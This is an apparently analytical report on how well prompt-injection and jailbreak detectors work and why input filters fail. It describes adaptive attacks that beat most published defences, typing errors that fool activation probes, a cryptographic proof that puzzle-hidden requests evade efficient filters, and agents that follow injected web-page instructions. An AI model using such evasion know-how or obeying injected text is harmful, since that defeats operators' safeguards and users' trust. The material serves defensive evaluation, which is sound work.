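Deepset's classifier has very high detection rates, but it would also block more than four in five harmless prompts. Protect AI's classifier instead misses too much. It detected none of the harmful requests, but Protect AI did not design it to find them. Its 8% detection rate is more surprising, because it is a prompt injection detector and had a recall of 99.74% in its developer's own test. This is probably because many public datasets use "prompt injection" for commands that users type themselves, which can look quite different from instructions hidden in a document or tool result.

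The probe in Fomin's paper caught 20.5% of prompt injections when its threshold was set to flag only 0.4% of harmless prompts, while Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3%. This contradicts the paper's introduction, where Fomin says that probes catch more prompt injections than Prompt Guard 2 at equal false positive rates. The probe did beat Llama Guard 3 at a 3% false positive rate, by 60.4% to 27.4%.

Language models used as judges are unstable in a different way. Fomin tested Llama 3.1 8B with four versions of its instructions, each on about 10,000 prompts.

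| Instructions to the judge | Prompt injections caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Basic request for a verdict | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Mentions injections hidden in content | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Casts the model as a "security analyst" | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Some of the difference between prompt wordings comes from the judge flagging more of everything. The "security analyst" version flagged 91% of one set of harmless emails, which would make it useless in an email assistant. But the second version caught twice as many injections as the first with fewer false alarms, so wording can also make the judge better at telling injections from harmless text. An operator who changes the wording has to measure both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate again. Larger models may be less sensitive to wording than this one, which dates from 2024.

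### When document length gives the answer away

A test can also mislead when its malicious and harmless examples differ in a way unrelated to the attack. Suppose every attack is a sentence or two long and every harmless item is a full-length email. A program that only counted words would get a perfect score, but it would miss an instruction hidden in a long web page and flag a two-line thank-you note.

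Something like this may have affected DeFuse, a detector for prompt injections with a delayed effect. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, trained it on 7,844 items, half of them raw emails from the energy company Enron and half synthetic attacks assembled from short phrases. They took care to avoid some giveaways, for example by writing the malicious instructions in ordinary language instead of a computer format. But real emails vary much more in length than the synthetic attacks do.

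DeFuse reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.9994, but Szczepaniak and colleagues acknowledge that it "needs length-aware thresholding", meaning thresholds that depend on document length. If DeFuse scored well partly because of differences in length, its near-perfect score is much less impressive than it looks. A simple precaution is to train a second classifier on length alone. If that classifier also does well, the test is not measuring what it should.

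### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Writing about prompt injection uses many of the same words as actual injection attempts. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested how often detectors confuse the two.

They trained three classifiers on about 27,000 prompts and first tested them on other prompts from largely the same sources. The best, a fine-tuned version of a small language model called DeBERTa, had an *F1 score* of 0.988. F1 combines precision *P* and the true positive rate *R* into one number,

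$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and 1 is a perfect score. The classifier flagged only 1.2% of the harmless prompts in this test.

Shire and Kim then gave the classifier 1,472 harmless prompts about topics such as security and developers' instructions to models. They had picked 872 of these by topic from public collections, and writers following fixed guidelines had produced the other 600. The classifier flagged 31% of the public prompts and 48% of the specially written ones. Another classifier, based on word frequencies, gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help making a legal research tool *resist* hijacking. Two people checked the labels on 200 of the prompts and disagreed only once about whether a prompt was harmless, so bad labelling can't explain the result. However, the prompts are deliberately difficult, so 31% is not an estimate of the everyday false positive rate.

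A higher threshold would not solve the problem. In one training run, 32% of the difficult prompts scored 0.9 or more, as high as many real attacks. None of the three classifiers had a threshold at which it kept an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging no more than 10% of the public prompts. The closest flagged 23% of them on average.

Shire and Kim added 419 harmless security-themed examples to the DeBERTa classifier's training data. Its false positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on the specially written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. Testing only on the specially written prompts would have made the problem look solved. Training examples closer to the public prompts might work better, but nobody has tested that on this benchmark.

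Released detectors made the same mistake to varying degrees. Protect AI's classifier flagged 22% of the difficult prompts and caught 86% of the attacks in the main test, while Prompt Guard 2 flagged 15% and caught 37%. Fomin found that Protect AI's classifier caught only 8% of prompt injections. The two detection rates for Protect AI are compatible because the attacks in PIDS-Bench are mostly of the kind that users type, but a buyer who saw only one rate would badly misjudge the product.

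### Web pages, screenshots and languages

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from the AI search company Perplexity and two universities, tested detectors on web pages. They built 38,675 pairs, each made up of a page with an injection and a copy without it. Most of the injections were ones that a working browser agent had encountered on live sites. The two pages in a pair share their subject, layout and nearly all their text, so a detector can't do well by recognising a type of page, and page length helps little.

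The way the injections were chosen probably makes the detectors look more accurate than they are. Three language models each voted twice on whether a page contained an injection, and the team kept only pages with at least four yes votes out of six. This would often have removed injections that such models tend to miss. One of the three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, was also one of the detectors tested.

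Even so, the false positive rates were high. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best F1 of the 16 models that worked from written instructions. It caught about 96% of the injections but flagged 14–15% of clean pages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4–5% of clean pages but caught somewhat under 80% of the injections. Chen and colleagues also trained a small detector, which beat all of these models on F1 and flagged between 1.4% and 7.4% of clean pages. However, they trained it on 29,500 pairs from the same benchmark, so its scores don't show how well it would do on outside data.

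The results also depended on the format in which the detector received the page. The three text formats were the page's HTML code, a simplified version called Markdown, and the *accessibility tree*, a structured outline of the page that browsers provide for screen readers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B caught 74% of injections in its best single format. It caught 88% when a detection in any of the three formats counted, but checking three formats also gives three chances of a false alarm.

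Screenshots were harder for some models than others. The F1 of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was 0.83 on its best text format and 0.79 on screenshots, while that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano dropped from 0.78 to 0.38. A detector's score on text is therefore little use to someone whose agent works from screenshots.

The benchmark covers dozens of languages. In 24% of the pairs, the injection and the page share no language, most often because the injection is in English and the page is not. But about 89% of the injections include English, and only 18 include Hindi. Chen and colleagues do not report detection rates by language, so it is unclear how well the detectors protect speakers of other languages.

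### Detecting an injection and resisting it

A model that can recognise an injection may still follow it. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models two separate jobs on the same pages. In one, the model decided whether the page contained an injection. In the other, it acted as an agent and carried out a user's task. The models followed injections in 11,035 cases, and in 74% of those cases the same model flagged the injection when its job was to look for one.

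Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 both had F1 scores between 0.87 and 0.90 as detectors. But Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.5. Part of the reason may be that the detection prompt asked directly about attacks, while the agent's prompt told it to finish the user's task without pausing for confirmation.

This test used a broad definition of "following" an injection, which included adopting a tone or format that only the injection had asked for. Another test, on 1,024 tasks, counted an attack as successful only if it achieved the attacker's whole goal. By that standard, the original injections succeeded on 2.05% of tasks against Sonnet 5 and 0.49% against GPT-5.5. So the 19.7% is not a rate of serious harm. It does mean that a separate detection step can be worthwhile even when the same model is both detector and agent, and that a model's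 good detection score is poor evidence that it will resist injections as an agent.

### Typing errors and better probes

Activation probes can fail on text that people read without difficulty. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added about three ordinary typing errors to each message, such as a neighbouring key or the wrong punctuation mark. They tested a linear probe that read Llama 3.1 8B's activations only at the end of the user's message. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless messages, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious messages without the errors and 85.4% with them. The area under the ROC curve fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so, as with Prompt Guard, it showed little of the difference.

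The geometry of the activations explains the failure. A linear probe's score depends on the angle between its weights *w* and the activation vector *h*, because

$$w \cdot h = |w|\,|h|\cos\theta$$

A single mistyped letter turned *h* by 43° to 56° on average at the affected token but barely changed its length. The disturbance faded to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. An error early in a long message therefore does little harm to a probe that reads only the end, but an error in the last word can do a lot.

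David and colleagues tried two ways of repairing this probe. The first was to retrain it on messages with typing errors. The second was to add about 30 tokens of fixed text after the message, so that the disturbance had time to fade, and read the activations at the end of that text. They discarded the added text before the model answered.

| Probe | Caught without typing errors | Caught with typing errors |
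|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Retrained on messages with errors | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Reads after the added text | 99.3% | 98.7% |

When errors were lighter, probes that pool information from the whole message lost at most half a percentage point, so they hardly needed repair. With a mistake in every second word, attention and MultiMax probes lost about 4 points, and a probe that averaged over the whole message lost 17. All the probe tests used one model, although the underlying rotation also appeared in two others.

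The added text also helped on whole datasets that David and colleagues withheld from training. It raised the detection rate from 38.9% to 47.2%, at a 1% false positive rate, on the seven datasets that contained both kinds of message.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested different wordings of the added text on three models, again withholding each dataset in turn. Asking the model to classify the message raised the average area under the ROC curve by up to about 0.04. By this measure, the meaningless labels "A" and "B" did roughly as well as "malicious" and "benign". At a 1% false positive rate, however, the meaningful labels did much better on Llama, where "A" and "B" gave a lower detection rate than adding no text. The table gives detection rates at that setting for the nine datasets that contained attacks.

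| Model | Average with no added text | Average with "malicious/benign" | Range across datasets with "malicious/benign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 51% | 31–94% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 30% | 35% | 0.5–77% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 18% | 42% | 4–84% |

The gains on Llama and Gemma are large for a change that takes so little effort. But even the best average detection rate is about half, compared with 97% for a similar probe on familiar data, and the probes still caught almost nothing on some datasets.

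### False alarms when attacks are rare

The share of malicious inputs on a live service is usually far lower than in any of these tests. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious, and its detector has a true positive rate of 90%. The detector catches 90 attacks and misses 10. The number of false alarms depends on its false positive rate on the other 999,900 requests.

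| | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,999 | about 500 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 15% |

A false positive rate of 0.05% is realistic for some systems, since Constitutional Classifiers++ would have refused about that share of real traffic. Assuming that the true positive rate stays at 90% is more optimistic. When Fomin raised the probe's threshold to reduce its false positive rate from 3.0% to 0.4%, the share of jailbreaks it caught fell from 55.6% to 20.4%.

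With automatic blocking, the service would block 111 harmless requests for every attack it stopped at the 1% rate, and between five and six at the 0.05% rate. The lower number may be acceptable if the attacks are dangerous and a blocked user can rephrase. Blocking is a bigger problem for an agent, which may need the blocked page to finish its work. When Chen and colleagues put their own detector in front of an agent, the detector blocked 6.9% of clean pages, and the share of tasks the agent completed on clean pages fell from 97.9% to 91.2%.

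Human review avoids most wrongful refusals but takes time. If each flag takes two minutes to check, reviewers have about 336 hours of work at the 1% rate and 20 hours at the 0.05% rate. At the 1% rate, only one flag in 112 is a real attack, and a reviewer who has dismissed the last hundred flags may well dismiss the next one even if it is real. At either rate, reviewers never see the ten attacks that the detector misses.

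Checking flagged inputs with a second detector can remove many false alarms. If the second detector also had a 90% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate, and its errors were independent of the first detector's, 81 attacks and about 100 false alarms would remain, for a precision of 45%. In practice the errors probably overlap, because harmless questions about security tend to trigger several detectors at once. People who often ask such questions will also be repeatedly flagged by mistake. Meta's advice to use Prompt Guard scores to find repeat attackers therefore needs care, since an account with many flags may belong to a security professional.

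## Can an input filter catch every attack?

No published input filter catches every attack, and there are three reasons to doubt that one ever will. Attackers can adapt to a filter, cryptographers have proved that no fast filter can protect certain models, and whether an input is harmful often depends on facts the filter does not have. Filters can still be worth having, because they stop some careless attackers and can work well on a narrow set of harms.

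### Attackers who adapt

Researchers first learned how much adaptation matters from work on images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten published methods of detecting adversarial images and got past all of them.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks to test published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections in language models. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences tested.

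Six of the 12 defences were detectors. The table shows results for five of them, tested with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent on AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that MELON's developers also used.

| Detector | Users' tasks completed | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
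| Model Armor (Google) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The fixed attack is a standard one supplied with AgentDojo. An operator who tested only with this attack would have concluded that MELON and PIGuard were perfect. The sixth detector, DataSentinel, went through a different test, and the attacks got past it every time. The simulated attacker its developers trained it against was evidently too weak.

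People did even better than the automated attack. More than 500 entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 challenges. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that the automated attack also tried, while the automated attack succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favors the humans, because hundreds of people could try each scenario and the automated attack had only one run. The best participant to try all 29 succeeded on 75%.

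The tests favoured the attacker, because the automated attack could see each detector's score and had up to 800 tries. Nasr and colleagues defend this by citing the usual standard in computer security, that a defence should hold against someone who knows how it works and has plenty of computing power. That is the right standard for deciding whether a filter can catch every attack, but it is less useful for predicting how many attacks will succeed against a particular service, where an outsider may learn only that a request failed. Still, anyone can download Prompt Guard or Protect AI's classifier and see its scores, so operators who use them can't count on keeping the scores secret.

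One reply is that most attackers are not this determined. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that detectors such as Prompt Guard caught roughly 70–100% of known jailbreaks at the input, and that in most cases fewer than 5% got through overall. Nasr and colleagues also accept that detectors stop some opportunistic attacks, but their table suggests that this depends heavily on the product. Prompt Guard and Model Armor hardly reduced the success rate of even the fixed attack. Protect AI's classifier halved that rate and PIGuard reduced it to zero, but with either one the agent completed only 39% of its users' tasks.

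Another argument for detectors is that they make attacks take more tries. The median did rise, from 13 tries to between 20 and 46. A program can easily make 30 more tries, but that may be too many for a person whose account the operator closes after five flags. The benefit therefore depends on the operator acting on the flags.

The contest gives mixed evidence on whether filters make attacks harder. With MELON in place, the share of submissions that succeeded fell for five of six models, in one case from 11.1% to 0.4%. With Prompt Guard in place, the share rose for five of six models. This probably doesn't mean that Prompt Guard helped the attackers, because contestants who had already won kept submitting shorter versions to earn more points. But the results show no sign that Prompt Guard slowed the attackers down.

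The strongest counterexample is Constitutional Classifiers++, in which paid attackers found only one serious jailbreak and no universal one. This is good evidence that a filter can be very hard to beat in a narrow area such as chemical and biological weapons, although the one tested also checks the model's answers.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios, with up to 15 tries each. The attacker saw every response, while the defending model started afresh on each try.

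| Defending model | Attacks that succeeded on the first try | Attacks that succeeded within 15 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Success rates were still rising when the tests stopped, and much of the increase came from attackers learning from earlier attempts. In a separate test on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the responses succeeded in 13 of 36 contests. Attackers with the same number of tries but without that history succeeded in none of 36.

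These models had no separate detector, so the rates measure only the models' own resistance. The study also helps explain why fixed collections of attacks make defences look good. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks, 67% of trials against the original model succeeded, compared with 12% against a different model. A collection built against older models may therefore fail against a new one even if the new model's detector blocks nothing.

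### What cryptographers have proved

A proof could show that at least some kinds of filter must fail, which the failure of 12 defences does not establish.

In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity filter raised no flags in 3,000 checks of fluently written attacks, at any of five thresholds. The attacks were at least as predictable as ordinary prompts, so no threshold could catch them without blocking most harmless traffic. A better filter might still tell attacks from harmless prompts by their meaning. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) asked whether there could be attacks that no fast filter can separate from harmless prompts.

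The setting has a model, a filter in front of it and a source of harmless prompts. The filter is *efficient*, which here means it runs much faster than the model. If the model takes about $t$ steps to produce a token, the filter must take far fewer than $t^{\varepsilon}$ steps, where $\varepsilon$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. For example, if $t$ were a trillion and $\varepsilon$ were ½, the filter would have to take far fewer than a million steps.

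The filter's developers can train it on real data and query the model during training, but the filter has no access to the model's weights. It must also let harmless prompts through; otherwise, a filter that blocked everything would count as a success. Companies use filters in much this way because a filter as large as the main model would be slow and expensive.

Two sources of prompts are *computationally indistinguishable* to these filters if no such filter can do noticeably better than chance at telling them apart. The measure for a filter $F$ is its advantage:

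$$\text{advantage} = \big|\Pr[F \text{ flags an adversarial prompt}] - \Pr[F \text{ flags a harmless prompt}]\big|$$

The two probabilities are the true positive rate and the false positive rate. If the advantage is close to zero, a filter that flags 1% of harmless prompts catches only about 1% of attacks, and one that catches 90% of attacks also flags about 90% of harmless prompts. The two kinds of prompt may still differ, but the filter can't detect the difference within its time limit.

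The proof assumes that *time-lock puzzles* are secure. These are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working at once, because each step needs the result of the one before. Ball and colleagues use a 1996 design by Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner. The solver starts with a number $r$ and squares it $t$ times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by $n$. The answer is

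$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

The maker chose $n$ by multiplying two secret prime numbers, which give the maker a shortcut. Take $n = 77$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$. The solver has to work through 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker knows that $77 = 7 \times 11$, so they can divide the exponent $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ by $(7-1)(11-1) = 60$ and keep the remainder, 4. Then $2^4 = 16$ gives the answer. Real puzzles use an $n$ so large that the solver cannot find the primes.

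Nobody has proved that solvers have no shortcut of their own, but cryptographers have studied the problem for decades and generally believe that none exists. A large quantum computer would break this design. Newer designs may resist quantum computers, though Ball and colleagues leave open whether the proof would work with those designs.

The theorem starts with any model $M$ and any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts $G$. Ball and colleagues prove that there are then a second model $M'$ and an adversarial source $G'$ with three properties:

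1. $M'$ responds to almost all prompts from $G$ exactly as $M$ does.
2. For any request in a set of harmful ones, $G'$ can produce a prompt that makes $M'$ respond almost exactly as $M$ would respond to the request itself.
3. No efficient filter can distinguish the prompts from $G'$ from those from $G$, except with an advantage that shrinks towards zero as the puzzle's numbers get longer.

In outline, each adversarial prompt looks ordinary but hides a harmful request that can be recovered only by solving a puzzle. $M'$ can run long enough to solve the puzzle, but the filter can't.

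The result is limited because $M'$ is a modified version of the original model, built to find and solve these puzzles. In *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by the theorem's co-author Greg Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) stress that the theorem does not show that any given deployed model can be jailbroken. It shows that there are models that no efficient external prompt filter can protect. Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), goes well beyond that.

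Ball and colleagues consider the theorem relevant in practice anyway. They note that weaknesses that once looked contrived have led to real thefts, including one of over $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum in 2016. In the later conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), they add that an outside body may want a filter that works for every model, whatever its internals. A single model like $M'$ is enough to make that impossible. This is a strong argument against relying on a filter to make an untrusted supplier's model safe, especially as attackers can already train backdoors into a model's weights. It is much weaker for a provider that filters the inputs to a model it trained itself.

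The conference version also includes small experiments on ordinary models. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of 1,097 jailbreak prompts, and Google's ShieldGemma let through 79%. Both filters did poorly, but these results don't test the theorem, because none of the models was an $M'$.

The theorem does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model, although Marinov and Fitzgerald note that anyone who trusted such a filter could use it in place of the model. Two variants of the theorem do cover such filters, but only if the model cooperates with the attacker through secret or public keys. The theorem also doesn't cover activation probes, because they read the results of the model's own computation. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals, which is a reason to study probes further but doesn't guarantee that they work.

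A newer theorem, from *The Defense Trilemma* (2026), concerns defences that rewrite prompts before the model receives them. It states that no such defence can leave safe prompts unchanged, give similar prompts similar rewrites and make every output safe. A defence that meets the first two conditions must also leave unchanged any prompt exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. Under a further condition, some prompts beyond the border remain unsafe after rewriting. The paper counts input classifiers among these defences, but the theorem doesn't seem to apply to a detector that blocks everything above a threshold, because such a detector can treat similar prompts very differently.

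### When the text is not enough

More computing power would not help a filter that lacks the facts it needs. Suppose the image service's coding agent reads a guide that tells the reader to install a package. The agent should install it if a developer asked the agent to follow the guide, but if the developer asked only for a summary, an agent that installs it has let the guide direct its actions. The guide is the same in both cases, so a detector that reads only the guide must give both the same score.

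Detectors do miss injected instructions that are harmlessly worded. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a test in which one such instruction sat inside an ordinary document. Protect AI's classifier gave it a score of 0.070, and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 gave it 0.005 and 0.003. A threshold low enough to catch it would probably also flag a great many ordinary documents. Nasr and colleagues likewise found that many of the successful attacks in their tests did not look harmful out of context.

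OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* compares detecting a malicious input to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, and warns that input classifiers usually miss fully developed attacks. Limiting an agent's permissions can at least reduce the damage from instructions that no detector could have judged correctly.

*AgentWatcher* (2026) gives the detector more context. Its detector is a language model that receives the user's task, the retrieved text and a set of written rules. Under one rule, an instruction is not an injection if it leads to an action the task requires. Under another, if the user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, instructions in that email count as harmless. These rules should prevent many false alarms, including some of those that MELON raised when users asked the agent to work through an online to-do list. But if someone has broken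 into Alice's account, a detector following the second rule would let the attack through.

Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, trained a small classifier to use context. It scores each sentence $s_j$ of a document $s$ that the agent has retrieved for a request $q$. An embedding model $\phi$ supplies the classifier's input:

$$x_j = \big[\;\phi(s_j)\;,\;\; \phi(q, s) - \phi(q, s \text{ without } s_j)\;\big]$$

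The first part represents the sentence alone. The second represents how much, and in what direction, the sentence changes the combined meaning of the request and document. A sentence that belongs in the document should have a different effect from one that doesn't. The software deletes sentences that score above a threshold and passes the rest to the agent.

Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik also trained versions of the classifier on reworded attacks. Raising the share of reworded attacks in the training data could make the classifier considerably harder to evade, with a moderate drop in completed tasks. Overall, the classifier beat existing defences on tasks completed, attacks stopped or both, including in tests with adaptive attackers. They present the result as a better trade-off between security and usefulness, and do not claim that the classifier stops every attack.

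Telling the model where text came from can also help it resist attacks. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defending model to prefer its original task when later text contradicted it. Across six scenarios, attack success fell from 41% to 26%. It fell to zero in two scenarios where the attacker faked authority, but didn't change in one where the model had to protect a secret.

How much context matters also depends on the harm. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, which probably helps to explain why Constitutional Classifiers++ does so well. The image service's filter has a harder task, because whether an edit is abusive can depend on consent, which the filter cannot detect.

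A filter can also lack context when a harmful aim is spread over several requests. Someone trying to track down a former partner might ask about an office address one day, a gym's opening hours the next and a bus route a week later. Friends and colleagues ask the same questions, so a detector that scores each request separately cannot distinguish the harmful ones, and flagging them all would make the service useless for everyday questions like these.

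Scoring the whole conversation should help, but the score may rise too late. For one monitor in *Breaking the Assumptions*, the intent became visible only in the accumulated framing, and by then the jailbreak had already succeeded. The monitor's alarms also didn't reflect how often each model was jailbroken. It raised alarms in 26.8% of cases with Gemma, which the attacks jailbroke 21.0% of the time, but in only 12.7% of cases with DeepSeek, which they jailbroke 75.7% of the time. Google's rolling-means probe had similar trouble with attacks that built up over several turns.

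There is some evidence that a longer memory helps. When Jain and colleagues gave the defending model access to the attacker's earlier attempts, attack success fell from 57% to 31%. This evidence is only indirect, because the attacker repeatedly attempted one goal instead of dividing it into innocent-looking parts. Memory also requires the operator to keep users' past requests and know which ones came from the same person. That is difficult when an attacker uses several accounts, and if the attacker splits the requests between two companies, neither has the full record.

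## How are code and components scanned once they exist?

When an input detector misses an attack that leads to new code, scanning that code gives the operator another chance to stop the attack. Operators also scan the packages, skills and model files they download. Some scanners compare a file with known malware or trace how data moves through the code. Others run the code and record what it does, or have a language model review it.

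### Vulnerabilities, malicious code and instructions to agents

People use "code scanner" for tools that look for different things. Many look for vulnerabilities, which are mistakes an attacker could exploit. Others look for malicious code, which is written to do harm. A few look for instructions aimed at an AI agent, or for places where such instructions could get in.

A tool built to find one of these can miss the others. Suppose the image service installs a package that resizes photos and also copies each one to a stranger's server. A vulnerability scanner may find nothing wrong, because the package does what its author intended. A scanner that checks only program code would miss a prompt injection in a skill's written instructions. A malware scanner isn't designed to flag a programmer's honest mistake, however dangerous.

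GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests* describes a tool that checks *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to code hosted on GitHub. It lists nine categories of finding, such as weak cryptography and risky default settings. All nine describe unsafe programming rather than deliberately malicious code, although some malicious code would probably fall into one of them anyway.

### Comparing with known threats

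The simplest check compares a file with known malware. A scanner can compute a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, and look it up in a list of hashes of known malware. False alarms are extremely rare, but changing a single character in the file changes the hash. Scanners therefore also use *signatures*, which are patterns shared by many versions of the same malware. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, runs ClamAV, a traditional malware scanner, alongside scanners made for model files.

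Reputation services judge a component by its history, including who published it, how long it has existed and whether anyone has reported a problem. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) describes a check of this kind on code written by outside agents such as Claude and OpenAI's Codex. GitHub looks up each newly added package in its database of security advisories. It also runs static analysis and searches the code for passwords and keys. If these checks find a problem, the agent tries to fix it before finalising the pull request.

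A new malicious package can pass all such lookups because nobody has reported it yet. Popularity is also a weak sign of safety because people can inflate it. In *MALTOTAL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) began their search for malicious GitHub projects with a list of projects that had abnormal popularity figures.

### Following data through the code

*Static analysis* examines code without running it. One common form, *taint analysis*, follows untrusted data from a *source*, where it enters the program, to a *sink*, where it can do damage. Suppose the image service lets visitors look up an album by name, and its coding agent has written these three lines:

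```
album = request.args["album"]
query = "SELECT photo FROM photos WHERE album = '" + album + "'"
photos = database.execute(query)
```

| Line | What the code does | What the scanner works out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the album name from the visitor's web request | Web requests are a source, so `album` is untrusted |
| 2 | Joins the name to a database command | `query` contains `album`, so it is untrusted too |
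| 3 | Sends the command to the database | `execute` is a sink, and untrusted text has reached it |

The scanner reports a possible SQL injection. If the developers fix this in the usual way, by sending the command and the album name separately, a scanner with a rule for this safe method will stop reporting the line.

Taint analysis depends on complete lists of sources and sinks. Until July 2026, CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis engine, did not list a type of C# web-page parameter as a source. An update that month added it, so CodeQL can now find SQL injections that start there (GitHub, release notice for CodeQL 2.26.0, 2026).

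The same update added a check for "system prompt injection" in JavaScript and TypeScript programs. The check presumably reports code that lets untrusted text into a model's standing instructions. Such a check finds a weakness in the application, so it would not flag a web page that contains an injection.

On 28 October 2026 GitHub announced a public preview of AI applications scanning, which it says detects risks such as indirect prompt injection in AI applications and agents. This feature is separate from AI Scan for pull requests, although the names are similar and the settings page groups the two together. Each has its own switch, so a company that has turned on only AI Scan for pull requests does not have the check for prompt injection risks.

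### Review by a language model

Fixed rules are poor at identifying a program's purpose, such as whether it is backing up files or stealing them. The best evidence of purpose is often in the surrounding code, the names and the comments. A language model can use all of these, and it can review code in languages for which nobody has written rules.

GitHub uses AI-based review mainly to fill gaps in the coverage of CodeQL, its rule-based scanner. GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (15 October 2026) announces scanning for PHP and other languages and formats that CodeQL does not cover. GitHub's *AI Scan for repositories in public preview* (28 October 2026) announces scanning of whole projects, including in languages that CodeQL covers, where AI can find problems that the rules miss.

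Developers cannot set the tool's findings on pull requests to block a change. The tool also skips pull requests from *forks*, which are separate copies of a project and the usual way for outsiders to propose changes. A company that wants to keep out malicious code from strangers therefore needs another check.

A model that reviews code may be vulnerable to prompt injection, because it reads the comments and other text that the code's author wrote. GitHub's tool ignores the instruction files that developers leave in a project for coding agents, which removes one route for injection but not all of them.

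Length is another difficulty. Zhao and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, 250 malicious projects in five programming languages. About a quarter of the projects were too long for the model, and it missed about 4% of the rest. When people first picked out the few lines that carried out each attack, all the projects fitted and the model missed about 0.5%. This suggests that irrelevant code makes attacks harder for a model to recognise. However, every project was malicious, so a model that always answered "malicious" would have scored perfectly.

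Their system, MalTotal, automates the selection. It first searches each project for *sensitive functions*, which run commands, use the network, work with files, read private data or encrypt data. Zhao and colleagues listed 2,147 sensitive functions built into the five languages. For functions from outside libraries, a language model reads the code and decides whether to add them to the list. It examined 27,746 and marked 694 as sensitive. A manual check of half of the 694 found only four errors, but it did not cover functions the model had marked harmless. If a project contains no sensitive functions, MalTotal does not analyse it further.

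The next step is *program slicing*, in which MalTotal works backwards from each sensitive function and keeps the code that could affect it. This includes the lines that supply its data, the conditions that decide whether it runs, and related functions up to three calls away. In one example, a program collects a user's browser cookies, which can keep someone logged in to a website, and sends them to a fixed web address. The slicer starts at the line that sends the data and works back to the web address and the function that gathers the cookies. Seeing these pieces together makes the theft clear, even though each might look innocent alone.

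Many slices overlap, so MalTotal merges two slices *A* and *B* if they share enough lines. Its measure is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{\text{lines in both } A \text{ and } B}{\text{lines in } A \text{ or } B \text{ or both}}$$

and it merges them when *J* exceeds 0.3. For example, two ten-line slices with six lines in common have a *J* of 6/14, or 0.43, and become one. DeepSeek-V3 then reads each remaining slice, gives a verdict and explains it.

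| Language | True positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 96.9% | 95.7% |
| JavaScript | 88.9% | 93.3% |
| PHP | 90.2% | 98.5% |
| Java | 88.0% | 97.1% |
| Go | 87.5% | 95.9% |

MalTotal's average F1 score was 93.1%. On Python, the best older tool came within a percentage point of it, so the main advance is that one system works in all five languages. The two rule-based tools that could also handle PHP, Java and Go had F1 scores of only 27% to 57%. However, the test sets for these three languages were small, with 75 to 143 malicious projects each.

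Slicing mainly reduced cost; removing it lowered F1 by only one to three percentage points. On a sample of 2,168 projects, the cheap screening and slicing together cut the text given to the model by 94% and the price from $86.25 to $5.19. MalTotal is in effect a cascade, like those that some input detectors use.

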